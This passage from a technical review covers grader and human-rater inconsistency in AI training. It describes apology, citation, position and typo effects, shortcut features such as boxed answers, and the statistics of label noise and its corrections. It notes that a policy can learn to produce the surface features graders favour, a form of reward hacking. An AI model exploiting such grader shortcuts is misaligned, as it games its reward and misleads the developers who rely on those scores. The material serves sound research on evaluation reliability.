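| Invented source | −7 (−48 to 2) | −5 (−8 to 0) |
| Longer wording | −5 (−25 to 8) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Closing offer of more help | 0 (−17 to 10) | 0 (−1 to 2) |
| First position | 0 (−36 to 64) | −4 (−29 to 18) |

Rerunning a grader on unchanged inputs changed up to 5.7% of its individual verdicts but moved win rates by less than 1 point, so chance does not explain the larger shifts. The apology had a much larger effect when the answers were otherwise identical, probably because the grader had no other difference to judge. Position had a larger effect when the answers differed. Most graders scored two copies of the same answer as a tie, but several of them strongly favoured one position when given two different answers.

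Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the apology effect to a correlation in ordinary data. Language models usually apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so an answer with an apology is more likely to be safe. A grader that has learned this association may treat the apology as a sign of safety even when harmful content follows.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers chose the closing offer of help because it, too, often follows a refusal, yet it had almost no effect. One grader, Command R, strongly preferred answers without the apology. The invented source may also be a poor test of irrelevant context. One of the answers consists of tweets claiming that aircraft spray the sky with unknown substances, and attributing them to "Wikipedia and academic research" arguably makes them more harmful, so a grader may be right to mark that version down.

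The overall style of an answer can also change a verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. People who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels chose the same label in at least 99% of cases, which is unusually good evidence that the rewrites were as harmful or harmless as the originals.

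Storytelling made three of the four safety graders miss more harmful answers. The share missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's grader, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. The fourth, Llama Guard 3, missed slightly fewer but wrongly flagged 18% of the safe answers, up from 12%. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four. There were only 50 harmful answers, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five answers.

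### Typing errors that turn neutral verdicts into biased ones

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, found that typing errors shifted the verdicts of two of four graders strongly in one direction. They used 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype. In one question, two named employees work a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The grader decided whether each response pointed to the first person, the second or neither. A verdict of "neither" counted as neutral, and either of the others counted as biased.

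The researchers then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and compared each grader's new verdict with its verdict on the clean text. The flip rate below also includes verdicts that moved from one person to the other.

| Grader | Flip rate | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
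| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

Ryu and colleagues compare these counts with an even split, but replacing verdicts at random would produce between 2 and 2.6 moves towards bias for each move away from it, depending on how often the grader called the clean text neutral. This is because any change from neutral counts as a move towards bias, while a biased verdict can change to neutral or to the other person. Llama's ratio of 120 and Qwen's of 5.6 are well above the random range, Gemma's 3.4 is not clearly above it, and GPT-5.4's 1.3 is below it. GPT-5.4's flips are also few enough that ordinary run-to-run variation could account for them.

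The result for Llama also does not depend on a few odd questions. The 3,822 responses come from only 42 questions, and when the researchers combined typing errors with informal spelling and missing punctuation, moves towards bias outnumbered moves away from it on 41 of them.

Their explanation is that the grader must process the whole response to reach a neutral verdict, while a fragment such as a person's name can be enough for a biased one. Errors make the whole response harder to read but leave some fragments intact. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. No human checked that the noisy responses kept their meaning, though the rules left every content word in place and in order.

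If training used verdicts like Llama's as penalties, a policy would lose reward for the spelling of a neutral response. The overall effect would look modest, because Llama's share of biased verdicts rose by only about 6 percentage points.

### Features that stand in for quality

Many of these results fit a common explanation, that graders learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with quality in the training data, so a grader can use it in place of quality. Comments were a shortcut in the earlier example of careful programmers.

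The Bradley-Terry model shows how correct labels can teach a shortcut. Suppose a reward model learns from pairs of mathematics solutions in which exactly one solution has its answer in a box. People always choose the correct solution, and in 90% of the pairs that is the boxed one. If the reward model cannot follow the mathematics at all, its loss is lowest when it gives the boxed solution a 90% chance of being preferred. This requires a score gap of

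ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2

The reward model therefore learns to add 2.2 points for a box. A model that can follow some of the mathematics will rely on the box less, but can still use it to judge difficult problems. When a wrong solution has the box and the right one does not, the model ranks them correctly only if its other evidence favors the right one by more than the bonus.

On data like its training data, this grader is right 90% of the time without reading any mathematics. Ordinary accuracy tests would therefore reward the shortcut, and only a test in which the feature doesn't track quality would reveal it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant likewise found that graders that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to apologies and other added features.

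If a cue adds a fixed bonus to an answer's score, it should mostly reverse close calls. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. Across most of their cues, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model had originally given its verdict a probability below 0.6, and 3% flipped when that probability was above 0.9. But an emotional tone and a fake citation in the better answer reversed even confident verdicts.

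Citations, order, emotional tone and claims about what most people prefer shifted the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts, without reversing its verdict. If a developer used the probability as a reward, those shifts would also affect training.

The evidence for shortcuts is strongest for the boxed answers, because swapping the formats moved the scores in the predicted directions. It is weaker for typing errors, which may simply make a text harder for a small model to read. The programs that check exact answers are not trained, so their failures come from rules that a programmer wrote. In each case, the reward depends on how an answer looks, so a policy can learn to produce the favoured look. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward.

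### What newer graders do

The reward models in reWordBench and the graders in both safety experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. Xin's checkers are current, and Ryu and colleagues tested both older and newer models, including Llama from 2024 and GPT-5.4 from 2026.

Lukassen and colleagues also gave the same tests to two older language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and to five from 2026. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of verdicts in one older model and 21% in the other, but at most 6% in any newer model. These figures are what remained after subtracting the percentage of verdicts that changed when the tests were rerun without the swap.

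Reasoning before the verdict may make graders less sensitive to the order of the answers. Subramanian tested this on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. When GPT-5.6 judged without reasoning, swapping the order changed 9.7% of its verdicts. With reasoning switched on, swapping changed between 1.4% and 2.6% of verdicts for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five newer models penalised them despite instructions to ignore length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that adding a harmless padding sentence changed 55% of verdicts from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 13% from the stronger MiniMax models.

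Graders' reactions to tone and citations have not weakened. Subramanian tested graders including GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, and found that rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed between 58% and 91% of verdicts, depending on the grader and the tone. Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts.

These large figures are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they appear. Both teams used the same published rewrites of factual answers. In each original pair, both answers are correct, and the "better" one is only clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite may well be less clear, and Lukassen and colleagues instructed graders to consider helpfulness as well as accuracy, so their graders could reasonably prefer the calmer answer.

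Subramanian used two models to check that the emotional rewrites kept the final answer and the substance. Nearly all passed, and excluding the others barely changed the results. But the check did not cover clarity, and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that only rewrites that hold clarity fixed could show how much of the effect comes from tone. They raise a similar doubt about the citations, because a grader that marks down an invented source may be penalising a real fault.

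## Human raters whose judgments depend on circumstances

People who grade answers can also reverse a verdict because of something irrelevant, such as the item they judged just before. This effect is harder to measure in people than in language models, because a person may remember an item and will not judge it fifty times.

Suppose a file of labels contains two entries for the same pair of answers, one preferring A and the other B. Without the raters' names and the times of the ratings, we can't tell which of several causes produced the conflict. Two raters may have disagreed because one likes short answers and the other likes detail. A single rater may have picked A when fresh and B at the end of a long shift. Or a rater may have had no preference and picked at random both times.

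The change over a shift is a cue-driven reversal and the random pick is run-to-run variation, but the disagreement between the two raters is neither. If both raters would repeat their choices, each label correctly records what one person prefers, and the developer has to decide whose preference to follow. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both be valid.

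### Disagreement between raters and inconsistency within one

Most agreement figures compare the judgments of different people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper attributes much of its model's remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But the same agreement rate could arise if the experts held firm, opposing views or if each expert's judgments changed from day to day.

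Only repeated labels from the same person can separate these explanations, so Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* for measuring agreement within annotators as well as between them. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight, but with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. Some of the other 32% may have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

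Inconsistency of this size can produce a lot of disagreement by itself. If a rater picks A with probability 0.8, two of that rater's verdicts match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two different raters who each pick A with probability 0.8 also match 68% of the time, even though they have the same preferences.

Individual raters are more consistent on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first, yet different people agreed little about similarity of meaning (an alpha of 0.33). Staying within one point is a lenient test, so the two results are not directly comparable. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023)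 also attributes much of the variation to differences between people. Its annotators could choose several labels for a pair of sentences but chose only one in 83% of responses, which suggests they had clear views but doesn't show whether those views were stable.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the sources of error with a sum:

tendency to give the correct label = true label + item difficulty + rater's habits + situation

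They applied a version of this model to 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators had labelled and explained. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Departures from the consensus depended mostly on the item, with a variance of 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between rounds, so difficult sentences explain much of the departure. Whether annotators rejected their own earlier labels depended mostly on the annotator, with a variance of 1.41 between annotators and almost zero between items. The estimate of 1.41 is rough because there were only four annotators.

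### Effects of what came before

The previous item is a circumstance that researchers can measure. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed scores for machine translations, which workers judged in sets of 100. A translation that followed a low-scoring one received a score 0.18 standard deviations lower, on average, than a translation that followed a high-scoring one. Averaging 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order. If each worker had seen a different random order, the shifts would have been independent and would have averaged out. (The two groups contain different translations, so some of the gap may be a real difference in quality.)

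The direction of the effect depends on the task. In two tasks with yes-or-no answers, workers were less likely to give a label if they had just given it. When workers scored headlines for anger, joy and other emotions, Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect on any single emotion.

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best item scored somewhat higher. Workers probably avoided extreme scores early on because they had not yet seen the later items. That is sensible if a score should show how an item compares with the rest of the set, but it still makes the score depend on the item's position.

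Long batches may also change how strict people are. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels from 908 people who each judged up to 50 tweets. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because each tweet had the same position for everyone who judged it, so different tweets are being compared. The significance calculation also appears to treat 44,550 labels of 3,000 tweets as independent.

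The layout of the questions gives a better comparison, because annotators judged the same tweets under each layout. Those who saw both questions on one screen called about 28% of tweets hateful at the start of a batch, compared with 35% for those who had first marked offensive language throughout the whole batch.

Earlier items can also give raters useful evidence. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, had workers rate the emotion in 2,574 speech clips. Some heard clips from different speakers in random order, and others heard each speaker's clips in sequence. Hearing the clips in sequence raised the average rating of how excited the speaker sounded from 3.61 to 3.79 for recordings made outside the exam period. Workers who heard clips in sequence agreed less with one another, but their ratings were closer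 to the speakers' own. The average gap for those recordings fell from 1.82 to 1.67.

The earlier clips are therefore probably relevant if the criterion is what the speaker felt, since they show how that person normally talks, but they are irrelevant if the criterion is how one clip sounds. The comparison also favours the sequence somewhat, because speakers rated whole sections of their recordings rather than single clips. *Affective Priming Score* (2025) describes an effect from earlier work that is harder to defend, in which people tended to attribute the emotion of the faces they had just seen to a neutral face.

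*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports a result that looks like severe inconsistency. Three annotators scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), and two of them scored 250 of the texts again after four months. Each annotator's new scores correlated more strongly with the other's new scores (0.68) than with their own old ones (0.58 and 0.42).

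The choice of texts explains at least part of this. The researchers selected 220 of the 250 because one annotator's first score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The first scores for such texts are likely to be unusual, so we should expect second scores to differ from them and to agree better with each other, even if the annotators were no more careful the second time. On the full set of texts, the same two people's original scores had a correlation of 0.63.

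One annotator said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they felt they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this could also explain some of the disagreement, but the researchers did not test it.

### Whether there is a settled preference to record

If the previous item can change a rater's verdict, the rater may never have had a settled preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into an argument about training data.

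The first premise is that people often construct a preference when asked, rather than recall one they already had. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. In later experiments, some people chose A over B when comparing them directly but scored B higher when rating them separately.

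In a newer study of preference labelling, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On 200 occasions, the page secretly replaced the answer they had chosen with the one they had rejected, and they did not notice 91% of these swaps. The participants were willing to justify choices they had not made, but this does not show that they would have chosen differently if asked again. The page showed the swapped answer alone, so they may have forgotten which unfamiliar answer they had picked.

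The second premise is that the preferences people construct depend on wording, order and whatever seems important at the moment. Ghafouri and colleagues tested wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But nobody had scored an identical prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much scores vary when the wording stays the same.

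The third premise is that training treats each label as a possibly noisy measurement of a stable preference. If all three premises hold, a reward model may learn effects of the questionnaire as if they were human values.

Some developers ask raters to apply the developer's standard rather than their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers, who wrote that they were aligning an early project's model to "our preferences" and gave raters instructions to follow. Under this approach, an unstable label is an error rather than a sign that no preference exists, but the labels still conflict.

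Ghafouri and colleagues think some kinds of variation are worse than others. One person scored a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply was balanced but evasive, and a rater can legitimately weigh both qualities. Another person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no real opinion to report. The reactor scores seem to depend on surface wording, a pattern the model should not learn.

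Defenders of current practice can reply that a preference that varies with context is still informative. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, equivalent to a score difference of about 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations, but they object that the model does not identify non-attitudes or responses to surface features.

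An invented example shows how far the reply goes. Each figure is the share of verdicts for A.

| Rater | A shown first | A shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference for A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Prefers A, but also favours the first answer | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| No view, picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| No view, picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With enough labels in both orders, the averages correctly show no preference for the two raters without a view, so the reply is stronger than the objection implies. But if A always comes first, the rater who picks the first answer appears certain that A is better. Developers also have to know which feature to balance, which is easier for order than for wording. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

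Averages over many people can be reproducible even when individuals vary. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly divided its labels into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between them. This is only partly reassuring, because a bias shared by all the raters would appear in both halves.

It is unclear how common non-attitudes are. In PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had rated near-identical material twice, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. In 44 of those 136, the prompt and answer were identical, and the researchers classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes. The 57% is therefore a share of ratings already known to be inconsistent. The researchers also relied on content to classify the cases, so a greeting counted as a non-attitude largely because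 it was a greeting.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could account for some of this difference, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

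### The rater's state

Mood and fatigue could affect many labels at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, define a rater's state as their internal condition while working, including their emotions, attention and how well they regulate both. They hypothesize that long periods of stressful work may change this state and, as a result, which answers raters prefer. Their paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements of raters.

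Suppose stress raises a rater's probability of preferring A by δ, and a fraction f of the labels come from stressed raters. The overall preference for A then rises by f × δ. If f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference for A becomes 53%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the shift. If the effects of mood varied in direction and averaged zero, they would act as ordinary noise.

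Raters may share a state because many work for the same contractor, with the same schedule, policies and material. Some may move between rating answers and moderating violent content, and some of the answers they rate may themselves concern abuse or self-harm. Sharing a state does not increase the average shift in this calculation, but it reduces how much information the labels contain. If n raters work in a group and their labels have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by

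1 + (n − 1)ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of a 50% preference rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, so a 3-point shift would be very hard to detect. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

The proposed audit would check whether labels change during a working session and over calendar time, controlling for the topic, the rubric and the model version. If raters' state affects their judgments, their preferences should shift as they see more distressing prompts, and raters who share conditions should shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that longer exposure will make raters favour answers that validate a person's feelings immediately and without reservation. Stable labels under these checks would count against the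 hypothesis.

Outsiders rarely have such records, so a second version of the audit examines trained models. It would give the models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how soon and how strongly they offer validation. A pilot would compare three training stages of one open model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that even a clear difference would not show what caused it, because a company may deliberately train its models to be warm with distressed users. Finding the cause would require records from raters or an experiment that varies their working conditions.

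Most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and studies of labels have generally not recorded the rater's state. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether certain phrasings in research papers were annoying. One annotator applied the label to 5.6% of items from 2026 papers in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which they labelled on a different day. The rate showed no trend within either batch. Mood could explain the jump, but the researchers had also analysed the first batch before the second began, which may have changed what the annotator noticed.

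## How cue-driven inconsistency differs from label noise

Training can usually tolerate some wrong labels. If the errors are random, they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, and a developer who knows the error rate can allow for them. A grader swayed by an irrelevant cue also produces wrong labels. Treating them as ordinary noise is sometimes safe, depending on how the cue is distributed across the material and whether any information available to the trained model predicts the errors.

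### From uniform flips to errors with a cause

The simplest model of label noise is uniform noise, in which every verdict has the same chance of being wrong. With 20% noise, the grader fails one in five correct answers and passes one in five wrong ones.

A class-conditional noise model has two error rates, the chance that a wrong answer passes (false positives) and the chance that a correct answer fails (false negatives). A strict program for checking mathematics might often fail correct answers but almost never pass wrong ones. Under this model, all correct answers are still equally likely to fail, whatever their subject or format.

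Under instance-dependent noise, the error rate can vary with the item being labeled. A checker might reject 5% of correct answers in the standard format but 45% of those written as decimals.

Cue-driven errors require one more variable. The chance of a wrong verdict becomes

P(verdict is wrong | r, x, z)

where r is the reward the answer deserves, x is the material and z is the cue. If the cue is in the answer itself, like an apology or a misleading comment, z is part of x and the errors are a case of instance-dependent noise. If the cue is a note in the grader's instructions, the policy never sees it.

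Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it is independent of the question and the answer once the true reward is fixed, and systematic if it depends on a property of the answer. A hidden cue can cause either kind of error. It has a definite effect on the grader, but the resulting errors may or may not be related to anything in the answers.

### How random errors shrink the reward

With class-conditional noise, a short calculation gives the effect on the average reward. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. A wrong answer (r = 0) passes with probability a, so its average reward is a. A correct answer (r = 1) passes with probability 1 − b, so its average reward is 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

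E[observed reward | true reward r] = a + (1 − a − b) r

The factor 1 − a − b is called J, or Youden's index. It is the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 for correct answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, so J is 0.7. With perfect verdicts, J would be 1.

Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, removes the constant a. The average update then points in the same direction as with perfect verdicts but is J times as large. If J is 0, a pass carries no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training with noisy verdicts, concludes that noise mainly changes the speed of learning as long as J is positive.

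A smaller signal still takes more answers to estimate. Suppose half the answers are correct and 30% of verdicts are wrong in each direction, so J is 0.4. The rewards vary as much as they would without errors, but the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers is only 0.4 times as large. Estimating the direction of the update equally well therefore takes about 1/0.4², or roughly six, times as many answers.

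Dividing by the group's standard deviation can shrink the signal further. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong answers is about 70% of its noise-free value when half the answers are correct. When only 5% are correct, it is about 45%, because false positives then greatly increase the variation in rewards. (These figures assume large groups.)

### Errors that repetition removes and errors it repeats

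Random errors also become less frequent when the grader judges each item several times and the majority verdict counts. Suppose each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The majority of nine verdicts is wrong only if at least five of them are wrong, which happens about 2% of the time.

Now suppose a cue always reverses the verdict on a fixed 20% of items. If the cue is present in all nine runs, every run repeats the error and 20% of the majority verdicts are wrong. Repetition can even raise the error rate. Suppose a quarter of the items carry a false note, and the grader defers to it in 80% of runs. A single run is again wrong on 20% of all items, but the majority of nine is wrong on 98% of the items with a note, or about 24.5% of all items.

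| Number of runs | Independent 20% errors on every item | Cue always reverses 20% of items | Note reverses 80% of runs on 25% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20% | 22.4% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 20% | 24.5% |

All three graders are equally accurate on a single run. Voting improves only the grader with independent errors, even though it looks the least reliable because two of its runs disagree 32% of the time.

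Real graders seem to repeat many of their errors. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tested Qwen 3 on summaries, the majority vote of three runs was only about 1 percentage point more accurate than a single run. The gain would have been almost 10 points if every item had the same independent chance of error in each run.

Using different graders helps less than their number suggests if they share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the earlier formula for raters who share working conditions, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44 between the models' errors.

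### When a hidden cue looks like noise

The false note can also behave like random noise. Suppose a faulty script adds it to a quarter of gradings, each chosen independently at random, and the note reverses the verdict 80% of the time on every kind of item. The policy has no access to the script or the note, so each verdict it receives has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of being wrong, whatever the answer contains. J is 0.6, and the policy's data would look the same if the grader had made random errors at that rate.

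The developer is better off, because deleting the note removes the errors at once. Repeated grading also works here if the script chooses the note independently for each run, and nine such runs bring the error rate down to 2%. Using the same note in all nine runs would only repeat its effect.

The equivalence fails if gradings share the cue. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 labels in ten batches of 100, and the script adds the note to a whole batch or to none of it. The expected error rate is still 20%. If the script added the note to each grading independently, the actual rate would nearly always be between 17% and 23%. When whole batches share the note, there is about a 1 in 18 chance that no batch has it and no label is wrong, and about a 1 in 13 chance that at least half the batches have it and roughly 40% or more of the labels are wrong.

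An irrelevant cue can do less damage when it affects every answer in a group than when it affects only one. Under GRPO, if a note leads the grader to fail the whole group, those answers give no training signal. If it leads the grader to fail only one of several correct answers, that answer gets a large penalty.

The equivalence also fails if the cue is correlated with content. Suppose the script adds the note only to database tasks, which make up a quarter of the total. The overall error rate is still 20% and the average J is still 0.6. But on database tasks the false positive and false negative rates are both 80%, so J is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. Training would make the policy worse at database tasks and better at everything else, and the average J would not show this.

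*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a milder case in which an average hid errors concentrated on certain tasks. Training a model on programming tasks with weak tests barely hurt its accuracy on separate problems. Yet nearly half of the reward that stricter tests would have withheld went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could be identified in advance.

### Preferences with a hidden cause

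With pairwise labels, the reward model has the choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose 70% of labels prefer answer A to answer B. Fitted to this pair alone, the Bradley-Terry model sets the gap between their scores at

ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

The gap is the same whether raters find A slightly better, 70% are certain of A and 30% of B, or everyone would choose A but a false note reverses 30% of the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that even a cue with a small effect, moving an even split to 53%, adds a gap of 0.12.

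With more than two answers, hidden causes can change the ranking of the answers as well as the gaps between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the rater followed. They prove that a reward model trained on such labels ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score.

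Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. One grader makes random errors on 40% of all comparisons. Another makes no random errors, but in 40% of its comparisons the prompt contains a false note that A is faulty, and the grader then ranks A last.

| | Random errors | False note about A |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 60% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 60% |
| B preferred to C | 60% | 100% |
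| Average win rate of A | 60% | 60% |
| Average win rate of B | 50% | 70% |
| Average win rate of C | 40% | 20% |

The note changes the ranking even though it makes only 27% of the labels wrong, whereas the random errors make 40% wrong and leave the ranking intact. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the labels affected by the note gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A won 60% of their direct comparisons. B gains from winning every comparison with C, none of which the note affected.

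Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if the hidden context adds an independent random amount to each answer's value, with all the amounts drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Ordinary inattention might satisfy this condition, but the note doesn't, because it lowers only A's value.

The main example from Siththaranjan and colleagues involves legitimate preferences. A chatbot advises school students on university admissions. Most users come from wealthy families and do not want to read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers value by 1 unit for each wealthy student and raises it by 10 for each poorer student, and 80% of users are wealthy. The average value of mentioning the grant is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the labels come from users who prefer answers without it, so the chatbot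 learns to leave it out. Comparisons record which option a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, and the researchers prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to recover the average value.

They propose a way to detect hidden context, which is to train a reward model that estimates both an average score and a spread for each answer. A statistic called r² then measures how much of the variation in value the answers themselves explain:

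r² = variance between answers / (variance between answers + average variance within answers)

They tested the method on a dataset in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. One version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined with no record of each label's type. A low r² is a useful warning that a variable may be missing, but random errors also lower it, and it does not show which variable is missing or whether that variable should have affected the labels.

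### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows a and b, the formula for the average reward can be turned around. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, develop two corrections on this basis. Their backward correction replaces each observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

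When a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a failure becomes −0.14. Correct answers pass 80% of the time, so their corrected rewards average 1. Wrong answers pass 10% of the time, so theirs average 0. But the correction magnifies chance variation when J is small. If a and b are both 0.45, J is 0.1, and a pass becomes 5.5 and a failure −4.5.

The forward correction needs only b. It multiplies the update for each answer by b if the answer passed and by b − 1 if it failed. When b is 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, which average 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. These averages again differ by J, and adding a constant to every weight does not change the average update, so the average update has the right direction.

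Cai and colleagues estimate b during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose a checker passes 600 answers and rejects 400, and the language model overturns 6 of the 40 rejections it reviews. Scaled to all 400 rejections, that gives an estimated 60 false negatives, so b is 60/(600 + 60), or about 9%. This estimate assumes that every pass and every decision by the language model is correct. With real checkers, this method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over training on the checker's verdicts alone, depending on the model.

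Both corrections only rescale a pass-or-fail reward or shift it by a constant. GRPO's standardisation cancels such changes, so in a group of two passes and two failures, each pass receives +1 and each failure −1 with or without the backward correction. Cai and colleagues therefore do not divide by the group's standard deviation. Even without that division, the average uncorrected update points in the right direction when error rates are constant. The corrections mainly affect the size and variability of the updates, and their balance with the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

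Corrections that use one value of b for all answers cannot remove the influence of a cue. Suppose a checker fails 5% of correct answers in the standard format and 45% of correct answers written as decimals. The two groups earn average rewards of 0.95 and 0.55, although a perfect checker would reward them equally. The correction either rescales this difference of 0.40 or leaves it unchanged, so the policy still learns to avoid decimals. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show that the remaining effect is a covariance, among equally correct answers, between the grader's errors and features that the update can make more or less common.

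They nevertheless tested the corrections on format-dependent errors with these two rates and a false positive rate of 20%. A small model's average benchmark score was 20.3% before training and 17.6% after training without a correction. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Since neither correction can offset the checker's bias against certain formats, the gain probably came from the changed size of the updates or from dropping the standardisation. A run with neither correction nor standardisation would separate these effects from any benefit of knowing the error rates.

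In this test, regrading exactly the same answer text would also have repeated any error. But apart from the format, the text gave no usable clue to which answers the checker would misjudge. Errors can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still be largely unpredictable for the policy.

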